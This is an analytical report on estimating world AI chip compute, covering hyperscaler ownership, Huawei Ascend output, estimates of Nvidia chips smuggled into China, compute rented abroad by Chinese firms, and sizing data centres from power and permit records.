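In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the first published world total, more than 15 million H100e. By April, the estimate for chips sold through the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e. The increase probably reflects both another quarter of sales and the revision to Google's TPUs.

Most of this compute belongs to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five US "hyperscalers" (the companies with the largest fleets of data centres). Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google had the most, about 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's own TPUs made up almost 4 million of these, with an uncertainty interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. The other four companies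 relied mainly on Nvidia chips.

Chinese customers owned just over 5 percent, including Huawei's chips but not smuggled ones. This is consistent with the customs-based estimate of about 10 percent, which counts chips by where they ended up rather than by who owned them.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives wide intervals for individual chips, typically extending a factor of about 1.5 from the median in either direction. Two companies' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which owns more, because if Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, both companies probably own more than estimated and their ranking stays the same.

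The 20 million also includes chips that were not yet in use. Epoch AI calculates that the count falls to about 16 million if chips take one quarter to begin operating. The gap is that large because the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

### What "Other" contains

The five hyperscalers own about 60 percent of Nvidia's compute. CoreWeave, Elon Musk's xAI and official Chinese customers own some of the rest, and Epoch AI labels the remaining quarter or so "Other". Smaller companies that rent out AI chips may own most of it. Many of them built their data centres under government-backed national AI programmes, which brought in 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. "Other" also includes Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

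"Other" is what remains after the researchers subtract the named owners' estimated shares, so it includes any errors in those estimates. If Microsoft bought 18 percent of Nvidia's chips but the researchers estimate 21 percent, "Other" will be 3 percentage points too low. The category is therefore poor evidence for how many chips small or unknown companies hold.

### From wafers to finished Huawei chips

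Huawei sold two main models of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. The 910B has one large logic die, which does the arithmetic, and the 910C has two. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated output by tracking the supply of parts.

Production starts with wafers, the discs of silicon on which a factory makes many dies at once. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies the size of those in the 910C, which are 665 square millimetres each. Some will have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. Patel and colleagues describe yields at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, as poor. If the yield is 40 percent, a wafer gives 32 working dies, enough for 16 chips at two dies per chip.

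Large dies are more likely to contain a defect. A simple model of this is:

**yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)**

A 40 percent yield for the 910C's dies implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the same defect density, 58 percent of them would work, and a wafer would give about 82 working dies, enough for 41 chips. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, while a 910C is about 0.8 times as fast, but the wafer would still produce 60 percent more compute than a wafer of 910Cs. According to Epoch AI, this probably explains why Huawei made its dies smaller.

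The next step is packaging, in which a factory mounts the logic dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a common base. A failure at this stage can waste every part in the package.

The SemiAnalysis figures imply that each 910C needs about eight stacks of HBM. Ignoring packaging losses, Huawei's possible output of 910Cs is the smaller of two numbers:

**working dies ÷ 2, or HBM stacks ÷ 8**

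Memory limited how many chips Huawei could make. It had plenty of dies, since it had received more than 2.9 million from TSMC, in violation of US export controls, on top of what SMIC could make. China had obtained about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of US restrictions in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by the end of 2025. They thought that CXMT, China's main memory maker, could supply only 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million chips with unlimited memory.

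### Six estimates for 2025

The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei alone would produce 805,000, while the Council on Foreign Relations used 800,000 as a deliberately high assumption. Epoch AI collected further estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Bernstein before settling on its own estimate.

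| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commerce Department | – | – | up to 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 | – |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 0 | 800,000 | 800,000 |

The totals differ by a factor of four, but they don't all cover the same chips. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure may include only chips made entirely within China. The total of 805,000 includes chips with foreign dies and memory. Those 805,000 chips contain about 1.46 million dies, and Huawei's estimated output for 2024 adds perhaps 560,000 more. TSMC's 2.9 million dies could in principle have supplied both. Huawei could therefore have shipped 805,000 chips even if China's own factories made the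 parts for only 200,000.

Patel and colleagues reject the 200,000 figure anyway. They argue that SMIC could make more than a million dies with only a small part of its advanced capacity, but the Commerce Department may have been estimating what SMIC would actually produce. In the same report, they expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though they expected a memory shortage to keep many of those dies from becoming finished chips.

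Confusing dies with chips can nearly double a count, since 805,000 chips contain almost 1.5 million dies. The Council on Foreign Relations cites another SemiAnalysis estimate, of up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. That chip count is too far below 805,000 for the difference to come from counting dies instead of chips. It is close to the later forecast for 2026 from Chinese-made memory alone, so the two estimates may rest on different assumptions about foreign memory.

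The estimates for the 910C conflict. For the same year, Bloomberg reported about 300,000 chips and SemiAnalysis estimated 653,000. Bernstein's total chip count is only 13 percent below SemiAnalysis's, but it includes far fewer of the faster chips. Its total computing power is therefore about 390,000 H100e, compared with 560,000 for SemiAnalysis.

Epoch AI sided with SemiAnalysis on the 910C because SemiAnalysis's work was much more detailed. Their similar totals are therefore not independent confirmation of each other. Epoch's interval for Huawei's 2025 output, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, excludes Bernstein's estimate, so it is too narrow if Bernstein was right about the mix of chip models.

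The Council on Foreign Relations called its assumption of 800,000 chips "very aggressive", although SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. The council's assumption is still somewhat generous because it treats every chip as a 910C, but this overstates total computing power by only about 11 percent.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, about five times what SemiAnalysis had thought possible with Chinese-made HBM alone. Half of them are a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses slower, more plentiful memory. SemiAnalysis had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for running leading models at scale. Huawei designed this version for the stage when a model reads the user's request, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does.

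| Chip and memory supply | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Ascend 950 with slower memory | 750,000 |
| 910C with stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950 with Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950 with smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 1.07 million Ascend 950s count as about half an H100 each and the 910Cs as about 0.8, for a total of roughly 880,000 H100e. Nvidia's estimated output is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e. Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, and no more than 6 percent even at the top of Huawei's interval and the bottom of Nvidia's.

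The Wall Street Journal also reported 1.5 million chips, but that was Huawei's own expectation. The 750,000 in the estimate comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, so both figures could be wrong if Huawei misses its targets. The comparison with Nvidia is more secure than the chip count, because even with twice as many chips as estimated, Huawei would produce only about 8 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

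### Stale prices, inventory, double counting and resale

Prices change quickly enough to distort a count. The central price estimate for an H100 or H200 fell from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025. An assessor who used the 2023 price would miss about one in six chips sold in 2025. By contrast, Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, charged about 26 percent more for its main AI chip in 2025 than in 2024, Epoch AI calculated. Demand had grown after the United States blocked sales of the H20, and Cambricon no longer depended on one large customer that could negotiate a discount.

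Production can differ from sales because chipmakers hold inventory. According to its annual report, Cambricon made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, so using the production figure would overstate sales by 9 percent. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, but acknowledges this may be wrong. The ownership figures exclude the $21 billion of inventory that Nvidia held at the end of 2025.

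Double counting is easy when totals and owners come from different sources. Epoch AI overstated the world total by about 1 million H100e because it counted Oracle's chips under Oracle's name without subtracting them from "Other", according to its *Changelog* (2026). Google's TPUs could cause a similar mistake. An assessor could safely credit all TPUs delivered by the end of 2025 to Google, but the AI developer Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, with deliveries apparently starting in 2026. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* described a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic as already under way. One gigawatt can power roughly 600,000 TPUv7s, the version Google released in late 2025. By comparison, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

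Checking sales estimates against the supply of parts can expose some of these errors. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* compares the memory, packaging and wafers needed for the estimated sales with how much of each the industry produced. This comparison would show if the estimated world total were far too high, but not if chips were credited to the wrong owner.

Resale causes errors in estimates of who holds the chips, because a chipmaker's revenue shows only that someone bought them. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers officially bought about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia. Adding its range for smuggled chips brings China's stock of Nvidia compute to between 700,000 and 2 million H100e, while Nvidia's worldwide sales stay the same.

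## Estimating smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

Sales records don't show who uses a chip after its first buyer resells it or rents it out. They therefore don't capture two large parts of China's compute, the chips smuggled into the country and the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Investigators have found some of each, and an assessor has to estimate the rest.

Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling into China through the end of 2025, one from cases of diversion outside China and one from the dealers who resell the chips inside it. Diversion is the redirection of chips from a lawful buyer or destination to a forbidden one. A smuggled chip is normally both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

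### Scaling up from known cases

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected 12 alleged chip diversions from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. The smallest case involves six chips, and the two largest account for almost 90 percent of the total computing power.

| Alleged diversion | Chips | H100e |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
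| Ten other cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. According to GZERO Media, the smugglers allegedly used dummy servers to fool inspectors. Epoch AI counts the servers as 141,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). This count implies 80,000 chips at about $31,000 each, and it assumes that half were B200s, a newer Nvidia chip about 2.5 times as fast as the H100. If all the chips had been H100s, the count would be 80,000 H100e.

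The number of these chips that reached China is less certain. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers there, although other passages suggest they believe at least half of the total arrived. Epoch AI assumed a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the servers that arrived. Counting only the $510 million gives about 29,000 H100e.

Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more processors than Nvidia counted, and the gap is unexplained. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the missing chips were B200s and that anywhere from none to all of them reached China.

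Much larger figures for Megaspeed have appeared, but most do not measure smuggling. *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* (Shilov, October 2025) covers a New York Times investigation of the company's roughly $2 billion of purchases. C4ADS (2026) cites $4.6 billion of imports between 2022 and 2025. Reuters then obtained internal records of contracts worth $13.3 billion, according to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, but these do not show that any hardware reached China. The only figure for smuggling itself is a claim of 240,000 chips worth $7.5 billion, from a single report mentioned in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. Megaspeed has denied any wrongdoing.

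Physical evidence is much scarcer. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported that, according to loan filings, a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed's former chief executive had a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips and one server of a similar type. Even if that server was also a full rack, the total would be 144 chips.

To get from the allegations to a total, an assessor has to remove the false or overstated ones and add the cases that nobody has found:

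**smuggled total = alleged diversions × share that is accurate ÷ detection rate**

Epoch AI's median estimate of the accurate share is 80 percent, which reduces 282,000 to about 226,000. The result then depends almost entirely on the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Smuggled total (H100e) |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 2.26 million |
| 25% | 902,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is 530,000 H100e, far below the 902,000 that the simple formula gives at Epoch's central detection rate of about 25 percent. The simple formula counts the two large cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, in full, while Epoch's simulation discounts each of them first. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, the alleged total falls to about 191,000 H100e, and the same formula gives 612,000. The rest of the difference presumably comes from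 how the simulation samples each discount.

The 90% interval for this route is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its lower end is below the sum of the allegations because the simulation allows that many of them may be wrong and that investigators may have already found most of the smuggling.

### How much smuggling comes to light

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI drew partly on the rates for two other offences, about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It considers these offences more like chip smuggling than the drug trade is, because chip smugglers also falsify business records. It also argues that detection is easier than interception, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender once can uncover the earlier shipments.

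These are reasonable arguments for a rate above that of drug smuggling, but they don't support any particular number. Tax agencies can audit a random sample of returns to learn what their ordinary checks miss. Nobody has done this with buyers of AI chips, whose records are spread over several countries. Replacing the drug-smuggling rate with the corporate-fraud rate in the simple formula would lower the total by about a quarter, from 902,000 to 684,000, and the true rate may not be close to either one.

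The study also gives two ranges for the rate. The main text has a 90% interval of 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25, and a footnote has 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5. The simulation probably used the footnote's range, because its median fits a lognormal distribution, which estimators often use for such quantities. The median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, which is 24.5 percent for the footnote's range and 28 percent for the main text's. In the simple formula, lowering the highest rate from 80 to 60 percent would raise the lowest total from 282,000 to 376,000.

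A single rate for all cases may also be misleading. Large schemes are probably easier to notice, because big orders attract attention. One broker's $120 million order triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Suppose investigators find half of the volume in large schemes but only a tenth of the volume in small ones:

1. Large cases: 252,000 ÷ 0.5 = 504,000.
2. Small cases: 30,000 ÷ 0.1 = 300,000.
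3. Total after the accuracy correction: 804,000 × 0.8 = about 643,000.

The rates are invented, but they give a result 29 percent below the 902,000 from a uniform rate of 25 percent. With these rates, almost 40 percent of the smuggled compute moves through small schemes, although such schemes make up only a tenth of the known allegations.

Cases that have emerged since the study show how much detection depends on luck. Taiwanese investigators looking into drug smuggling came across an alleged scheme to export 130 Nvidia servers illegally, according to Tom's Hardware. At eight chips per server, the 74 servers that reached China held about 600 chips. The discovery suggests that similar schemes have gone unnoticed, but it can't show how many.

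Authorities may also know about smuggling that outsiders do not. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a source as saying that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce". Epoch AI could count only public cases, so it needed the share of smuggling that becomes public, which is lower than the share that officials detect. If investigators found 40 percent of smuggled chips but only half of those chips appeared in public cases, Epoch would need to divide its public count by 20 percent to estimate the total.

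### Counting sellers inside China

Epoch AI's second estimate avoids the detection rate for diversions, but it needs assumptions about a market that few people have seen from the inside:

**smuggled total = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that go through sellers**

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times counted nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. Epoch AI, following CNAS's estimate for 2024, set a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers for that year. It widened the interval to 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting.

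The volume per seller is even less certain. Some dealers sold dozens of chips a month, while others mentioned deals of hundreds or thousands. Epoch AI used a range of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per seller per year and a median estimate of 82 percent for the share of chips that goes through sellers. With 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, the estimate for one year is 75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82, or about 146,000 chips. An average of 500 chips per seller would give about 46,000, and an average of 5,000 would give about 457,000.

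The width of the interval depends on how the simulation draws the sellers' volumes. CNAS drew one average for the whole market, so volumes could be high across all sellers in one run and low in the next. This makes the interval too wide, and CNAS's 90% interval for 2024 ran from about 20,000 to 800,000 chips. Drawing a separate volume for every seller makes the interval too narrow, because high and low volumes cancel out. Epoch AI combined the two approaches, using a random factor shared by all sellers and additional variation between individual sellers.

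The United States blocked sales of the H20 from April to July 2025, and demand for smuggled chips rose. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in those months, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Because one dealer, Gate of the Era, accounted for about $400 million, Epoch AI allowed for much larger sellers during the ban.

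The 82 percent figure is hard to check. Epoch AI reasons that dealers operate openly and that every known diversion went through middlemen. But middlemen have to advertise or find clients, so reporters can discover them more easily than a company that arranges its own imports. The known cases would look much the same even if companies were quietly importing half of the chips themselves. The estimate could also err in the other direction, because if dealers often sell to one another, adding up their sales counts the same chip more than once.

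This route gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged random draws from both routes, with more weight on diversion, to reach its combined estimate of 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement between the two routes' estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, is encouraging but not strong evidence. Each route's interval spans a factor of nine or ten, so the intervals would probably have overlapped even if one were badly wrong.

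### Comparing the estimates

Epoch AI's estimate is higher than CNAS's for 2024 and ChinaTalk's for 2025. All three have large margins of error, and the two later estimates are based partly on the earliest.

| Year | Other estimate | Chips | Epoch AI, chips | H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

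For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30 percent more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk does, and about 19 percent more computing power per chip. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the smuggled chips were B200s or the even newer B300s. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times both support the view that such chips made up a large share, but neither gives an exact figure.

ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e also counts each of the roughly 140,000 chips in CNAS's median estimate for 2024 as one H100e. ChinaTalk reasoned that smugglers would choose the best chips available, but CNAS had assumed that about a third were A100s, which are less than a third as fast as H100s. With CNAS's mix, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000 H100e.

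C4ADS counted only shipments and purchases it could find in documents. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the shipments contained around 450 chips, so the two sets of records together cover about 500.

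That is roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the number of chips smuggled, because the purchase records cover only a few months and many documents don't name the chips. Its work is better evidence of smuggling routes and buyers than of how many chips are smuggled.

### Converting 1.5 gigawatts into chips

The highest claim came from SemiAnalysis in November, when Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure excludes models that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules and comes from the firm's paid database, which tracks the production and destination of AI chips.

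The number of chips behind this figure depends on the power counted per chip. Tom's Hardware divided the total by the rated power of an H200 (0.7 kilowatts) and of a B200 (1 kilowatt), which gave 2.14 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. But SemiAnalysis may have included power for the rest of the server. An H100 and its share of a server need about 1.3 kilowatts.

| Power per chip | What the figure would cover | Chips | H100e |
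|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.7 kW | H100s or H200s, chips alone | 2.14 million | 2.14 million |
| 1.0 kW | B200s, chips alone | 1.50 million | 3.75 million |
| 1.3 kW | H100s with their share of the server | 1.15 million | 1.15 million |

Only the last result falls within Epoch AI's interval, which ends at 1.6 million H100e. A B200 with its share of the server needs roughly 1.8 kilowatts, which would mean about 830,000 chips, or 2.1 million H100e, and that is also above the interval.

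The estimates also have different dates. Epoch AI's ends in December 2025, and SemiAnalysis made its claim more than ten months later. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 pace of 480,000 H100e a year, Epoch AI's median estimate would have reached about 1.1 million by mid-November 2026, and the top of its interval about 2 million. The table's 1.15 million H100e would then be close to the median, and its 2.14 million just above the interval. The 3.75 million would still be far above the interval. It would require a detection rate of about 6 percent if the known allegations had stayed at 282,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's range for the rate starts at 10 percent.

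SemiAnalysis later published some supporting evidence from trade statistics in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are worth 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Most of that gap could be innocent, since China lists the country where goods were made and Taiwan lists the country it ships them to. The stronger evidence is that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. *No Red Flags* puts this trade at at least about $11 billion in 2026.

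At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. If all the chips were B200s, they would come to 550,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure for all of 2025. The chips alone would need 0.2 gigawatts, and the complete servers would need 0.4. The public data therefore support at most perhaps a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years and on sources that only SemiAnalysis can see.

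Some of the expensive servers may also have been legal. US chipmakers had received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Those chips may not have been delivered, but the presence of an H200 in China is no longer proof of smuggling. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so deliveries on that scale would add more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

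### Official figures and Nvidia's position

In July 2025, US officials estimated that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). Bloomberg had found plans for about 115,000 of them in western China, but people familiar with US investigations doubted that any network could smuggle so many. The Supermicro indictment later suggested that 25,000 was much too low, because the $510 million of servers it traces to China in April and May 2025 would by themselves have held about 16,000 chips.

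In a joint statement since reported by Business Today, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars" worth of chips. At $30,000 per chip, each billion dollars represents about 33,000 chips. The statement covers only the smuggling that prosecutors have alleged, so it does not estimate the total.

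Tom's Hardware also reported SemiAnalysis's claim that the Commerce Department had reached a similar conclusion about the scale of smuggling. This second-hand report adds little evidence for the 1.5-gigawatt estimate, particularly if the department's analysts had consulted SemiAnalysis's data. If the department published its number and method, outsiders could check whether its figure agrees with the estimate.

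Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. He had earlier said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track, according to Quartz. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, contradicted that earlier claim.

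Huang still denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules. He said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but had not finished investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If the investigation found the missing processors outside China, Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions would shrink by 111,000 H100e, almost 40 percent of its total. In the simple formula with a 25 percent detection rate, the estimate would fall from 902,000 to 547,000.

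Nvidia knows what it sold and to whom, so it is a better source than outsiders on the initial sales. But Huang attributed the smuggling to customers several steps removed from Nvidia. If he is right, the company's sales records can't establish how many chips were smuggled. Nvidia also has an interest in a low estimate, since a high one strengthens the case for stricter controls on its sales.

### Chips rented abroad

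A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can use them without bringing them into China. This generally seemed to be legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms had access to about 1.03 million H100e this way, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips.

ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria got this number by listing known and reported clusters abroad and giving each a range of possible sizes. The largest uncertainty came from a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in the Malaysian state of Johor. Zakaria added projects by Tencent and Alibaba across South-East Asia, and used tender documents and other reports for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. A few sites, including those of the Chinese company INF Tech, have narrow ranges because their chip counts are confirmed.

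Zakaria then applied a multiplier for undiscovered access. This is another form of the detection-rate problem, since using a multiplier of 1.5 means assuming that researchers have found two-thirds of the total. If the known clusters held 700,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.2 would give a total of 840,000 and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million. Zakaria thinks smaller cloud companies are the least understood part. He had heard many stories of Chinese customers asking them for access, but could not find out how many companies had agreed.

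Other evidence makes a total of around a million plausible. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity being built in Malaysia over a few years. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of the capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. If the same share applied to all 3 gigawatts and the space were full of H100 servers at 1.3 kilowatts per chip, Chinese firms would be using 1.5 million H100s in Malaysia alone. That is an upper limit for a future date, because some of the capacity was unfinished and some holds ordinary servers.

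The estimate is also near the low end of Cassia King's outer bounds for rented US compute, which run from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. ChinaTalk's range lies almost entirely within these bounds, but King's upper limit is so high because the public evidence rules out little.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This argument seems weak, since during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. The developer in China only sends instructions and training data and collects the results. Chinese rules on exporting user data may be a bigger obstacle. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the new US rule also requires a licence when remote access is used to train models for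 Chinese firms, so US officials evidently think training abroad is practical.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world uses restricted chips to give companies based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The rule also covers chips already installed (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), and existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

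ChinaTalk's estimate of a million H100e therefore describes the situation before the rule, and the amount could fall sharply in 2027. Some renting can continue because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see. ByteDance could benefit greatly from this exemption. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures would help outsiders count the chips there. But customers who need a licence and can't get one now have a reason to conceal their identity by renting through another company, so assessors may have to treat part of the rental market as they treat smuggling.

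Whether such rentals were lawful in earlier years is also disputed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the Commerce Department maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited them, although the rule's wording did not expressly cover remote computing and officials did not enforce it that way. An assessor who adopted the department's position would have to reclassify a large part of the million rented chips in ChinaTalk's estimate from lawful to unlawful use.

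### The smuggled share of China's compute

Epoch AI calls its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e roughly a third of China's compute. This is true of the chips inside China, but the share is much lower if the total includes chips rented abroad. The table combines each of the two smuggling estimates with ChinaTalk's figures for the other sources of compute.

| Source of compute | With ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate (H100e) | With Epoch AI's (H100e) |
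|---|---:|---:|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 460,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 904,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| **Total inside China** | **1,816,000** | **2,024,000** |
| Smuggled share | 25% | 33% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 1,026,000 |
| **Total available to Chinese firms** | **2,842,000** | **3,050,000** |
| Smuggled share | 16% | 22% |

Using Epoch AI's estimate, adding the rented chips lowers the smuggled share from a third to between a fifth and a quarter. The share would be 25 percent at the low end of ChinaTalk's rental range and 17 percent at the high end. The uncertainty about smuggling matters more, because across Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips, their share of the compute inside China ranges from 18 to 54 percent, or from 11 to 40 percent when the total includes rented chips.

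Adding the two categories can also count some chips twice. Megaspeed both imported chips and rented out computing power, and one of its largest customers was a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Dnews describes an order of 440 Nvidia systems for $1.52 billion under an agreement to supply that subsidiary with computing power. At about $3.5 million each, the systems were probably whole racks of 72 chips, or nearly 32,000 chips. If these racks are running in Malaysia for Alibaba, their chips count as rented. But if some of those chips are among the 50,000 that Nvidia could not find, Epoch AI's simulation has counted part of them as smuggled.

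## Measuring data centres from power, images and public records

Every AI chip needs electricity and cooling, whether its owner bought it legally or smuggled it in. An assessor who knows where a data centre is can therefore estimate its compute from its power supply and cooling equipment, without tracing how the chips got there.

Companies quote either of two power figures for a data centre, and the two are easy to confuse. IT power is the most that the servers and other computing equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that facility power at full load is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers and 1.4 times for other operators. The developer Vantage describes a Texas site as 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts to about 2 gigawatts for the whole facility.

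### Permits and grid connections

In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute when they run. The permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough to carry the whole site at full load, so forty 3-megawatt generators would suggest a facility of about 120 megawatts. This estimate can be much too low for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have less backup than their full load requires. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, but plans change, and some local governments don't put permits online.

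Grid connections can also help estimate a data centre's power capacity. For Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened in 2024, the local utility published a map showing an 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. Later satellite images showed a third substation. An analyst writing for the Federation of American Scientists inferred from its size that it could also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the extra power xAI had requested.

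Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, puts the power supply of the Colossus 1 data centre at about 500 megawatts, with 300 from the grid and 198 from 12 gas turbines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power at 340 megawatts. At 1.4 times that, the whole facility would need 476 megawatts, which is close to Cleanview's total. Mistaking the 500 megawatts for IT power would overestimate the site's IT power by almost half.

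A new grid connection doesn't show how much power a site is receiving. By 1 December 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a regional utility, had connected the larger Colossus 2 site to its grid. Musk said this would add almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm that figure or how much power was available immediately (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*).

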